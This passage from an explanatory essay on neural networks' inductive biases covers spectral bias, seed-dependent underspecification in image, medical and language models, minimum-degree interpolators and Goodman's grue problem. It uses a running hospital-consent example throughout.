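This becomes a preference for smooth functions because λ falls as frequency rises. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the eigenvalue for each frequency when the data are spread evenly over a sphere, and their predicted learning times matched those of both shallow and deep networks. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), λ falls polynomially with frequency when the function between the layers is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and exponentially when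 that function is infinitely smooth. If λ fell as the square of the frequency, a pattern with ten times the frequency would take about a hundred times as many steps. With an exponential fall, the number of steps soon becomes impractical as frequency rises.

### The cost that nobody wrote down

The order of learning doesn't fully explain how a network behaves on new cases, because with enough training it fits every component of the training data. But gradient descent also favors one of the many functions that fit the data.

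Each step moves the weights along some combination of the rows of J, which has one row per training example. A weight change at right angles to all the rows would leave every training output the same, and gradient descent never makes such a change. Any other weights that fit the data differ from the ones gradient descent finds by such a change, so by Pythagoras' theorem they are farther from the starting point. Gradient descent thus finds the fit closest to the starting weights.

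That distance can be written as a cost on functions. Suppose the network starts with outputs near zero and learns a function with coefficient c_i on component i, where the components and their eigenvalues now refer to all possible inputs. One unit of movement in the direction for component i changes its coefficient by √λ_i, so reaching c_i takes a movement of c_i/√λ_i. The squared distance is

Σ c_i² / λ_i.

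This is the network's counterpart of an ILP cost function. It penalizes components with a small λ much more than those with a large one. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) also likens spectral bias to an explicit penalty of this form.

In the consent case, let each input be +1 for consent and −1 for refusal, and let the output be +1 for "permitted" and −1 for "forbidden". Every function of the two inputs is a sum of four components: a constant, the patient's answer, the family's answer, and the product of the two answers, which is +1 when they agree. For illustration, let λ be 1 for the first three components and 0.1 for the product, which changes sign whenever either input changes.

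| Component | λ | Coefficient in "both consent" | Coefficient in "the two agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | −½ | 0 |
| Patient's answer | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Family's answer | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Product of the answers | 0.1 | ½ | 1 |
| **Cost, Σ c_i²/λ_i** | | **3.25** | **10** |

The agreement rule costs about three times as much. The lowest-cost function that fits the three examples isn't limited to +1 or −1 on the missing case, where neither party consents. It outputs about −2.1 there, which means "forbidden". If λ were 1 for all four components, both rules would cost 1 and the output would be exactly 0, which favors neither rule. As λ for the product approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum-degree interpolator, the fit with the least weight on high-order interactions.

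This preference depends on the vocabulary, just as rule length does. The hospital's alternative form records agreement instead of the family's answer, so agreement becomes a single input with λ = 1 and the family's answer becomes the product, with λ = 0.1. The same calculation then gives an output of about +0.7 on the missing case, so the network would permit the procedure when neither party consents.

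The derivation describes an idealized network. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves a version of the result for networks of finite width, but acknowledges that it shares the known limitations of work on this linear regime and leaves more general settings to future research. Ordinary networks also change their internal features as they train, which the linear approximation leaves out. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a broader link between small weights and simplicity, in which minimizing the size of a network's weights already strongly favors functions with short programs.

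### Networks without the preference

The main objection to this case is that some networks have no preference for simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the preference by studying untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of its outputs by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures largely agreed.

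Networks with ReLU produced simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. Complexity rose sharply with depth or weight size in networks that used tanh, sine or Gaussian functions between the layers. Two other common components kept complexity down. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept functions simple even in deep networks. Multiplying internal signals together made the functions more complex, while adding units to each layer had no effect.

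Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights directly set the strength of each wave in a sum of waves, and with random weights its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network like any other, but the trained network was practically useless for predicting new cases. Gradient descent therefore can't supply the whole preference for simple functions by itself. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, also found that some networks that run on quantum circuits lack this preference. She proved that, with one way of encoding the inputs, any circuit that can express every Boolean function has no preference among them. A different encoding favored simple functions but made some functions impossible to express.

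Sometimes a preference for complexity is useful. In one of the *Neural Redshift* experiments, networks had to add up a list of integers, take the remainder after dividing by M, and report whether it was at most M/2. Smaller values of M make the answer change more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new cases. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned them toward greater complexity. A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to rely on an easy but irrelevant feature.

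These results limit the claim to particular network designs, but the popular designs tend to prefer simple functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, layer normalization and residual connections became popular partly because researchers kept what worked on real data, which tend to have simple patterns. On this view, people chose the networks' bias through decades of trial and error, without writing it down.

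Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain components that can bias them toward either simple or complex functions. *Neural Redshift* includes a test of the language model GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Given one random starting token, the model tended to generate fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its activation function made the sequences simpler or more complex, depending on the replacement.

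In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the standard transformer's bias is the best available. They replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in a small transformer with adjustable curves, fitted the curves to held-out data from one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On some algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. But the gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the altered designs did worse than the standard transformer.

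On ordinary text, the gains were small but mostly consistent. On a collection of children's stories, the new curves usually improved next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point, and designs fitted to one text or code dataset worked about equally well on the others. Standard transformers thus seem to have a bias that suits language fairly well and arithmetic poorly. The experiments were tiny by the standards of current language models, and according to the study, the differences may vanish with more data.

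On some algorithmic tasks, standard transformers trained with different random seeds varied widely in accuracy and learning speed. This variation largely disappeared with curves fitted to the task. Teney and colleagues take the variation as a sign that these tasks are underspecified and that the architecture's bias doesn't suit them.

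## The case that training leaves the choice to chance

Even a network that prefers simple functions can usually fit the same examples with several fairly simple ones. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a network's bias, whatever it is, often doesn't determine behavior that matters in use. A training pipeline could return many equally accurate predictors, and which one it returns can depend on something as trivial as the random seed. They tested this in 2020 on image classifiers, medical systems and an early language model. Researchers have since run similar experiments on newer language models.

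### What early case counts leave open

A simulated epidemic shows the mechanism without any neural network. The model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The transmission rate is β, and people stay infectious for D days on average:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β or D separately.

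Suppose infections initially grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. They peak when the number of susceptible people, S, has fallen to N/(βD), where N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection. The share of the population infected at that point is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

| Days infectious, D | Transmission rate, β | β − 1/D | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
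| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |

All three rows fit the early data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Two of their fits predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The simulated data came from exactly this model, so a wrong model can't explain the failed forecasts. Epidemiologists get around the problem with outside evidence, such as studies of infected patients to estimate D and data on social contacts to estimate β.

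The same thing can happen in the consent example. Suppose the hospital's records include only cases in which the patient and family gave the same answer, which left the rule learner with two tied rules. Take a network with no hidden layers, whose output is

a × (patient's answer) + b × (family's answer),

with answers coded as +1 and −1 as before. It fits every record whenever a + b = 1. Each record pushes a and b by the same amount, so gradient descent never changes the difference a − b. But a − b is also the network's output when the patient consents and the family refuses. If the starting weights are 0.3 and 0.1, training ends at 0.6 and 0.4, and the network permits the procedure. If the seed happens to swap the starting weights, the network forbids it.

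D'Amour and colleagues also mathematically analyzed much larger networks, each with a hidden layer of random, fixed weights and a trained output layer. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random hidden weights had the same error on familiar data. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's hidden weights, could triple that network's error while barely affecting the other's.

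### Retraining with only the seed changed

For real networks, nobody can list all the equally accurate predictors, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled a few. They trained the same pipeline several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the resulting networks had nearly equal held-out accuracy. Then they ran a stress test, which uses cases designed to reveal behavior that held-out accuracy does not measure. They checked how much the networks' stress-test results differed, whether held-out accuracy predicted the differences, and whether the differences were systematic.

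Changing the random seed can show that a pipeline is underspecified but can't show that it isn't, because it explores only a small part of what the pipeline could return. Developers also choose the learning rate, the batch size and how to represent the data, often for convenience, and other choices might produce predictors that differ more than those from different seeds.

The main image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. A second set contained 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a network to a task. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives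 the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrupted | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

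The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. Accuracy on the originals was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on corrupted images. The larger network was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies.

Two copies with the same accuracy can also give different answers. On average, two ResNet-50 copies trained with different seeds disagreed on about 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, disagreement rose from 6% to 25%. Part of the increase occurs because ObjectNet is harder. The ResNet-50 error rate also roughly tripled, from 24% to 74%, and two networks that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers.

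### Medical systems and gender stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in systems intended for hospitals. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial weights for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Two copies' risk estimates were about equally reliable on each of the original four types but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth. A clinic that bought the fifth type after the network had passed its tests would not know whether its copy was the more or the less reliable one on that camera.

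Another system predicted acute kidney injury from the records of about 700,000 patients in the United States. Kidney patients who need close monitoring may have blood tests at unusual hours, so a network can use the time of a test to predict injury, even though the time partly reflects hospital routine. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell, and the versions' scores varied more. The changes reversed decisions in two versions that differed only in seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary held-out data, so the network hadn't needed the time to predict well on that data.

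The language experiment used BERT, a model that Google introduced in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 predictors for each task. In one task, the predictor rated how similar two sentences were. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers compared its rating for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They correlated the gap for each occupation with the percentage of its workers who are women.

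That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 predictors, although they performed the task about equally well. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Accuracy had little relation to how much a predictor relied on gender. Predictors that shared a pretrained copy tended to resemble one another, especially on the pronoun task, so some of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

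### One hundred models that passed the same test

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already reported a more extreme case. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier between runs.

On held-out sentences similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526.

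McCoy and colleagues then tested for a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The assumption holds for "The actors that danced encouraged the author", which implies "The actors encouraged the author". It fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these swapped sentences, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

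A copy that always used the shortcut would score 0%, while guessing would score 50%. Even the highest-scoring copy was only modestly better than guessing, so it hadn't fully learned the right rule. The copies were also reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of stress-test sentences, so the seed mattered greatly for only one kind of sentence.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and that more consistent behavior may require a stronger inductive bias. In support, they cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fit two different generalizations. In some types, different copies strongly favored different generalizations. Other types learned the same generalization every time, which shows that the type of network can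 determine the result even when the data fit both.

### How much of the variation is noise

A basic objection is that two equally good networks will rarely get the same score on a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between runs is due to the finite test set. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other, so picking the highest-scoring run would gain almost nothing on new photographs.

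Jordan's method treats each test image as a coin. If image i comes out wrong in a fraction ε_i of the runs, and the coins are independent, then the error rate on n images has a variance across runs of

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

If the observed variance is larger than independent errors would produce, then errors tend to occur together, and some runs really are better than others. Jordan proves that this excess variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of test examples, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' true accuracy. For CIFAR-10, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and he observed 0.149. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy is therefore only about 0.03 points, the square root of the difference between the squares of those two figures.

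When he repeated the analysis with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the variation in their true accuracy depended on the test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. With that much variation, 50 runs will on average include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. A network's accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset was usually almost unrelated to its accuracy on another.

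Jordan writes that the reason for this increase is unknown, but that his results agree with an earlier theory based on a simple classifier. According to that theory, performance on kinds of input missing from the training data depends more on the starting weights when there is no pretraining. The consent network above behaves this way because training on the records never changes a − b.

D'Amour and colleagues had made a similar check with permutation tests, which estimate how much the copies' accuracy would vary if the errors were distributed among them at random. On ordinary ImageNet images, the observed variation was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was much greater than chance would produce (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001, respectively).

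The two studies are therefore consistent. Jordan's finding even supports the premise of the retraining experiments, because it shows that the copies are equally accurate on familiar data. But his method casts doubt on small differences in small stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues had only 287 images from the unfamiliar retinal camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, though the extra variation was still larger than they would expect from noise (p = 0.007). Their evidence is weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its copies seemed to differ in accuracy by skin type, but only one of the four types they tested showed more variation than noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). Noise can't explain the range of 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps.

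The accuracy of some fine-tuned language models varies between training runs even on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases and estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the fine-tuning seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

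Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't give a reason to prefer its result. Jordan trained pairs of networks with identical seeds, but multiplied a single starting weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 passes through the training data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

### Language models trained from different seeds

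The pretraining seed is harder to study because each new seed requires another full pretraining run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 such runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds. The only two outliers were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

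The models' individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then fell to about 0.5. If answers to four-option questions are spread evenly across the options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option about 62% of the time.

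Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to follow this process in more detail. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For two models with probabilities p and p′, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

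Σ p(s) log(p(s) / p′(s)),

summed over all tokens s. It is zero when the models make identical predictions.

Training went through four phases. Until about step 16, every model treated all tokens as roughly equally likely. By step 256, the models had become more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context. Their predictions of real text kept improving even as they diverged. In the last phase they slowly became more alike again, the larger ones faster. The smallest never really reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

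The models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the". They disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. We would expect this if training leaves a model's behavior to chance only where data are scarce. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five seeds on fewer than 5,000 tokens of English, and no model had more than 410 million parameters, so we can't tell from their study whether much larger models agree on rare words.

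### Does scale remove the luck?

Other results suggest that size and data can make particular abilities more reliable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds on addition problems up to a certain length, then tested them on longer problems. At the smallest size, every run failed. At many larger sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could do the longer problems and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but if a researcher trains only one model at each size, the ability may seem to appear suddenly at a particular size.

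They found a similar pattern in two Qwen language models. To avoid repeating all of pretraining, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, 80 times for each model, and continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. So did all 80 copies of the smaller model when exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture.

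*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sudden, random gains during training in the same family of models that van der Wal and colleagues used. A model gained an ability when it learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task, known as the attention pattern.

Training runs with different random seeds can have similar average scores but differ more on individual tasks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a baseline language model differed by only 0.5 points in their average score across a set of tasks, but by 1.6 points on a grammar benchmark. The study was testing an extra stage of training before ordinary pretraining. The measured effect of this stage on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have made it look either harmful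 or helpful.

The most detailed recent study is Yang and Park (2026), *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. The text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Cities appeared only as codes, without coordinates, so a model could learn their positions only from the statements. The final pretraining losses all fell within 5% of one another.

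Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning problem, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. On new problems of this kind, the median accuracy was 89%. On problems that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss predicted generalization poorly, as only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

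The difference seems to lie in how each model represents the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed problems from 17% to 90%, while giving them shuffled coordinates didn't help. Yang and Park also trained two unlucky models to imitate the internal activity of a lucky one, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate only the lucky model's outputs left them at about 7%.

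They call pretraining a lottery, but the usual outcome was failure on mixed problems. The lowest tier contained 216 of the 278 models, and a few seeds avoided it. This suggests that the models share a bias toward representations that don't suit the task, and that chance determines the exceptions.

Yang and Park saw differences between seeds in ordinary language models too. They took models from the collection that van der Wal and colleagues released, fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, and asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds for models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. The larger models did better overall, but the gap between their best and worst seeds was about twice as wide. Even if larger models make more similar predictions at the end of pretraining, they may still respond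 differently to fine-tuning.

All these models are much smaller than current commercial systems. The largest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention has ten models with 7 billion parameters each, and these were not public at the time. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their results hold for much larger pretraining runs.

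## Do networks and rule learners choose the same rule?

On the three consent examples, a rule learner that minimizes rule size and a network that favors slowly varying functions both forbid the procedure when neither party consents. They might agree because the network's preference is a numerical form of the preference for short rules, or only because the example is so small. They can disagree on larger problems, and even on consent once the hospital adds a column to its form.

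### Measuring a function by its degree

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues give the most exact description of which rules networks tend to learn from yes-or-no inputs. They train a network on every case in one part of the input space and test it on the rest. The consent examples have this form, since they include every combination except the one in which neither party consents.

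With inputs coded as +1 and −1 as before, the earlier sum of four components for two inputs extends to any number of inputs, d:

f(x) = Σ c_T × (product of the inputs in T),

where T runs over every subset of the inputs, and the empty subset gives a constant. To find a coefficient c_T, multiply f by the corresponding product in each of the 2^d cases and take the average. Let x₁ be the patient's answer and x₂ the family's. For "both consent", the coefficient on x₁x₂ is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. This sum is the Fourier–Walsh expansion. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x₁x₂ has degree 2.

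A function's degree profile lists the total of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. One function counts as simpler than another if it has the smaller entry at the first degree where their profiles differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the simplest function that fits all the seen cases, and there is always exactly one.

| Function | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Constant | Output when neither consents |
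|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The two agree": x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "Both consent": (x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

All three functions fit the examples. Any function that fits them and outputs v on the missing case has a coefficient of (v + 3)/4 on x₁x₂, so the product term disappears only when v = −3. The minimum-degree interpolator is therefore x₁ + x₂ − 1. If we count negative outputs as "forbidden", it agrees with the shortest rule in all four cases.

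### What the proofs cover

Abbe and colleagues prove that random-features models, which have fixed random hidden weights and a trained output layer, learn the minimum-degree interpolator under certain conditions. The target must depend on a fixed number of inputs, while the total number of inputs, d, and the size of the hidden layer grow without limit. The proof relies on high-degree products making up very little of each hidden unit's output. The average squared coefficient on a product of degree k is of order 1/d^k, so the network needs squared output weights of order d^k to give that product a coefficient of 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it avoids high-degree products wherever a combination with smaller weights also fits the data.

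This is the sum Σ c_i²/λ_i from the earlier discussion of gradient descent, with λ shrinking by a factor of d for each extra degree. If we set all the constants in these estimates to 1, the fit to the consent examples with the smallest sum outputs about −0.8 when the form has only the two consent columns, about −2.5 with 13 columns of irrelevant facts added, and about −2.9 with 98 added. Irrelevant inputs thus strengthen the preference for low degree.

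The other proofs concern linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, trained on data in which one input never changes. Such a network could give that input its own weight or absorb its effect into the constant term. Abbe and colleagues prove that, in two-layer networks and in a simplified design of any depth, the weight on that input approaches zero as the starting weights get smaller. They conjecture the same for ordinary deeper networks.

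Random-features models have exceptions too. With ReLU, a product of three inputs is no easier to represent than a product of four. In an experiment where the network could replace a product of four inputs with a product of three, it gave the two equal weight.

The paper's evidence for transformers is experimental. The researchers trained a transformer that reads all its inputs at once on functions of 15 inputs, ten times per function, and the learned functions came very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. When the target was the agreement rule with the "neither consents" cases missing, the coefficient on x₁x₂ was near zero. Ordinary multilayer networks had a weaker bias toward low degree and kept part of the high-degree product. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee for transformers that learn low-degree functions, but it assumes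 an idealized learner that looks for weights whose loss barely changes when they are disturbed. Gradient descent might not behave that way.

### The consent task in trained transformers

*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) repeated this task with five random seeds. Each case again had 15 inputs, of which only two mattered, and the target rule was again agreement. The standard transformer scored 100% on the kinds of case it had seen and 0% on the others, so all five networks answered "forbidden" when neither party consented. A hospital would want that answer, and it counts as a failure only because the researchers had made agreement the correct rule.

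These networks' mean squared error of 1.41 on the test set suggests that they didn't fully converge to the minimum-degree interpolator. If the four combinations of consent were equally common in the test set, the networks' typical output when neither consented was about −1.4, which is closer to the −1 of "both consent" than to the interpolator's −3.

In another task, the networks had to report the majority vote of three voters, and the training data contained no case in which the first two both voted no. The minimum-degree interpolator is

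(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

When the first two voters vote no, the low-degree rule outputs the third voter's vote, which is right half the time. The standard transformer's accuracy on these unseen cases averaged 60% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would produce almost the same figures. If that is what happened, the preference for low-degree rules determined the result in four runs, and the fifth found the true rule by luck.

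A learner that minimizes rule size would make the same mistake as the four. In every training case where the third voter is in favor, at least one of the others is too, so the motion passes. The shortest program therefore has two rules, "passes if the third voter is in favor" and "passes if the first two are in favor". It has five literals, while the true majority rule needs nine. It gives the same verdict as the minimum-degree interpolator on all eight combinations of votes.

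Ma and colleagues changed the networks' answers by restricting which inputs they could combine. A transformer's attention scores determine how much each position draws on every other position. The researchers added a mask, a table of numbers, to these scores. The mask initially left the relevant pairs almost untouched and divided the weight on all other pairs by e^20, or nearly 500 million, but training could adjust it. With the mask, all five runs scored 100% on the unseen cases in both tasks.

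Masks filled with random numbers or zeros left accuracy on unseen cases of the consent task at 0%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra adjustable numbers. The mask also had to be strong. Dividing the unwanted weights by about 150 had no effect on this accuracy, and dividing them by about 22,000 raised it to only 59% on average. When the researchers built the same attention pattern into the starting weights, training soon erased it and accuracy stayed at 0%.

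It is less clear why the mask leads to agreement in particular, since it doesn't rule out "both consent", which depends on the same two inputs. Hiding the irrelevant inputs can't be the whole explanation, because Abbe and colleagues found a strong low-degree preference on this task even with few irrelevant inputs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on an "oracle assumption" that the designer knows in advance which interactions matter.

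### Adding a word to the vocabulary

Changing a rule learner's answer takes much less work. Suppose the hospital keeps the two consent predicates and adds a third, `agree`, which is true when the patient and family give the same answer. The shortest rule is now

`permitted(A) :- agree(A).`

It has size 2 and fits all three examples, while "permitted if both consent" has size 3. The program therefore permits the procedure when neither party consents, even though the patients and labels have not changed.

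The minimum-degree interpolator changes less. With agreement as a third input z, it becomes (x₁ + x₂ + 2z − 1)/3, which outputs −⅓ when neither consents. Its selection criterion penalizes squared coefficients, which favors spreading the weight over several inputs, so this fit uses all three, while the rule learner needs only one.

| Columns on the form | Shortest rule | Its answer when neither consents | Output of the minimum-degree interpolator |
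|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, family | Both consent | forbidden | −3 |
| Patient, family, agreement | Agree | permitted | −⅓ |
| Patient, family, agreement recorded twice | Agree | permitted | +⅕ |
| Patient, agreement | Agree | permitted | +1 |

Replacing the family's column with agreement flips both learners, as before, but adding agreement as an extra column flips only the rule learner. Recording agreement twice flips the network too, but a second name for the same predicate doesn't make any rule shorter. These outputs follow from the definition of minimum degree, and a trained network might behave differently, especially in the second row. With the illustrative costs used earlier, which are the same for the constant and a single input, the second row's output would be close to 0.

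Nelson Goodman posed the philosophical version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words support different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The mention of a date in its definition is not by itself a reason to reject "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

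The consent vocabulary has the same symmetry. We would define "agree" using the two consents, but someone who started with "patient consents" and "agree" could just as easily define "family consents" as "the patient consents and they agree, or the patient refuses and they disagree". Goodman's solution was to trust "entrenched" predicates, which people have already used in successful predictions. In a hospital, this favors consent over agreement, but it relies on a history of predictions that the three examples don't contain.

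Kolmogorov complexity limits the dependence on language but doesn't remove it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any given output differ in length by at most c, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. Switching languages can therefore reverse the order of two hypotheses only if their lengths differ by at most 2c. This bound helps when one hypothesis is thousands of bits longer than another, but not when two rules differ by one literal. Defining "agree" from the two consents takes two rules of three literals each. The rule learner's cost leaves out those six literals because the definition is part of the background knowledge. If the cost included them, "both consent" would be the cheaper rule, at 3 literals against 8 for the rule that uses "agree".

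Vocabulary also matters for a network that writes formulas. In *Boolformer*, d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to read a function's complete table of answers and write a compact formula using AND, OR and NOT. It wrote exact formulas for comparing two numbers with up to ten input bits in total, but only up to four bits for parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Parity needs the most operators in this vocabulary because the researchers left out XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With XOR, parity on ten bits takes nine operators.

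### Architecture as a vocabulary

A network's architecture plays a similar role, since it makes some functions easier to represent than others. The choice of activation function had this effect in the earlier experiments with random weights. But the functions that are easy for a network to represent don't necessarily have short rules.

The rule "the first input is 1" has two literals. A majority rule for 15 inputs has 57,915 if the vocabulary has no word for counting, because it needs a separate rule for each of the 6,435 groups of eight inputs. The first-input rule also has a much lower degree than majority. Yet in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers can't learn the first-input rule when inputs are long enough, and find in experiments that transformers reliably learn majority.

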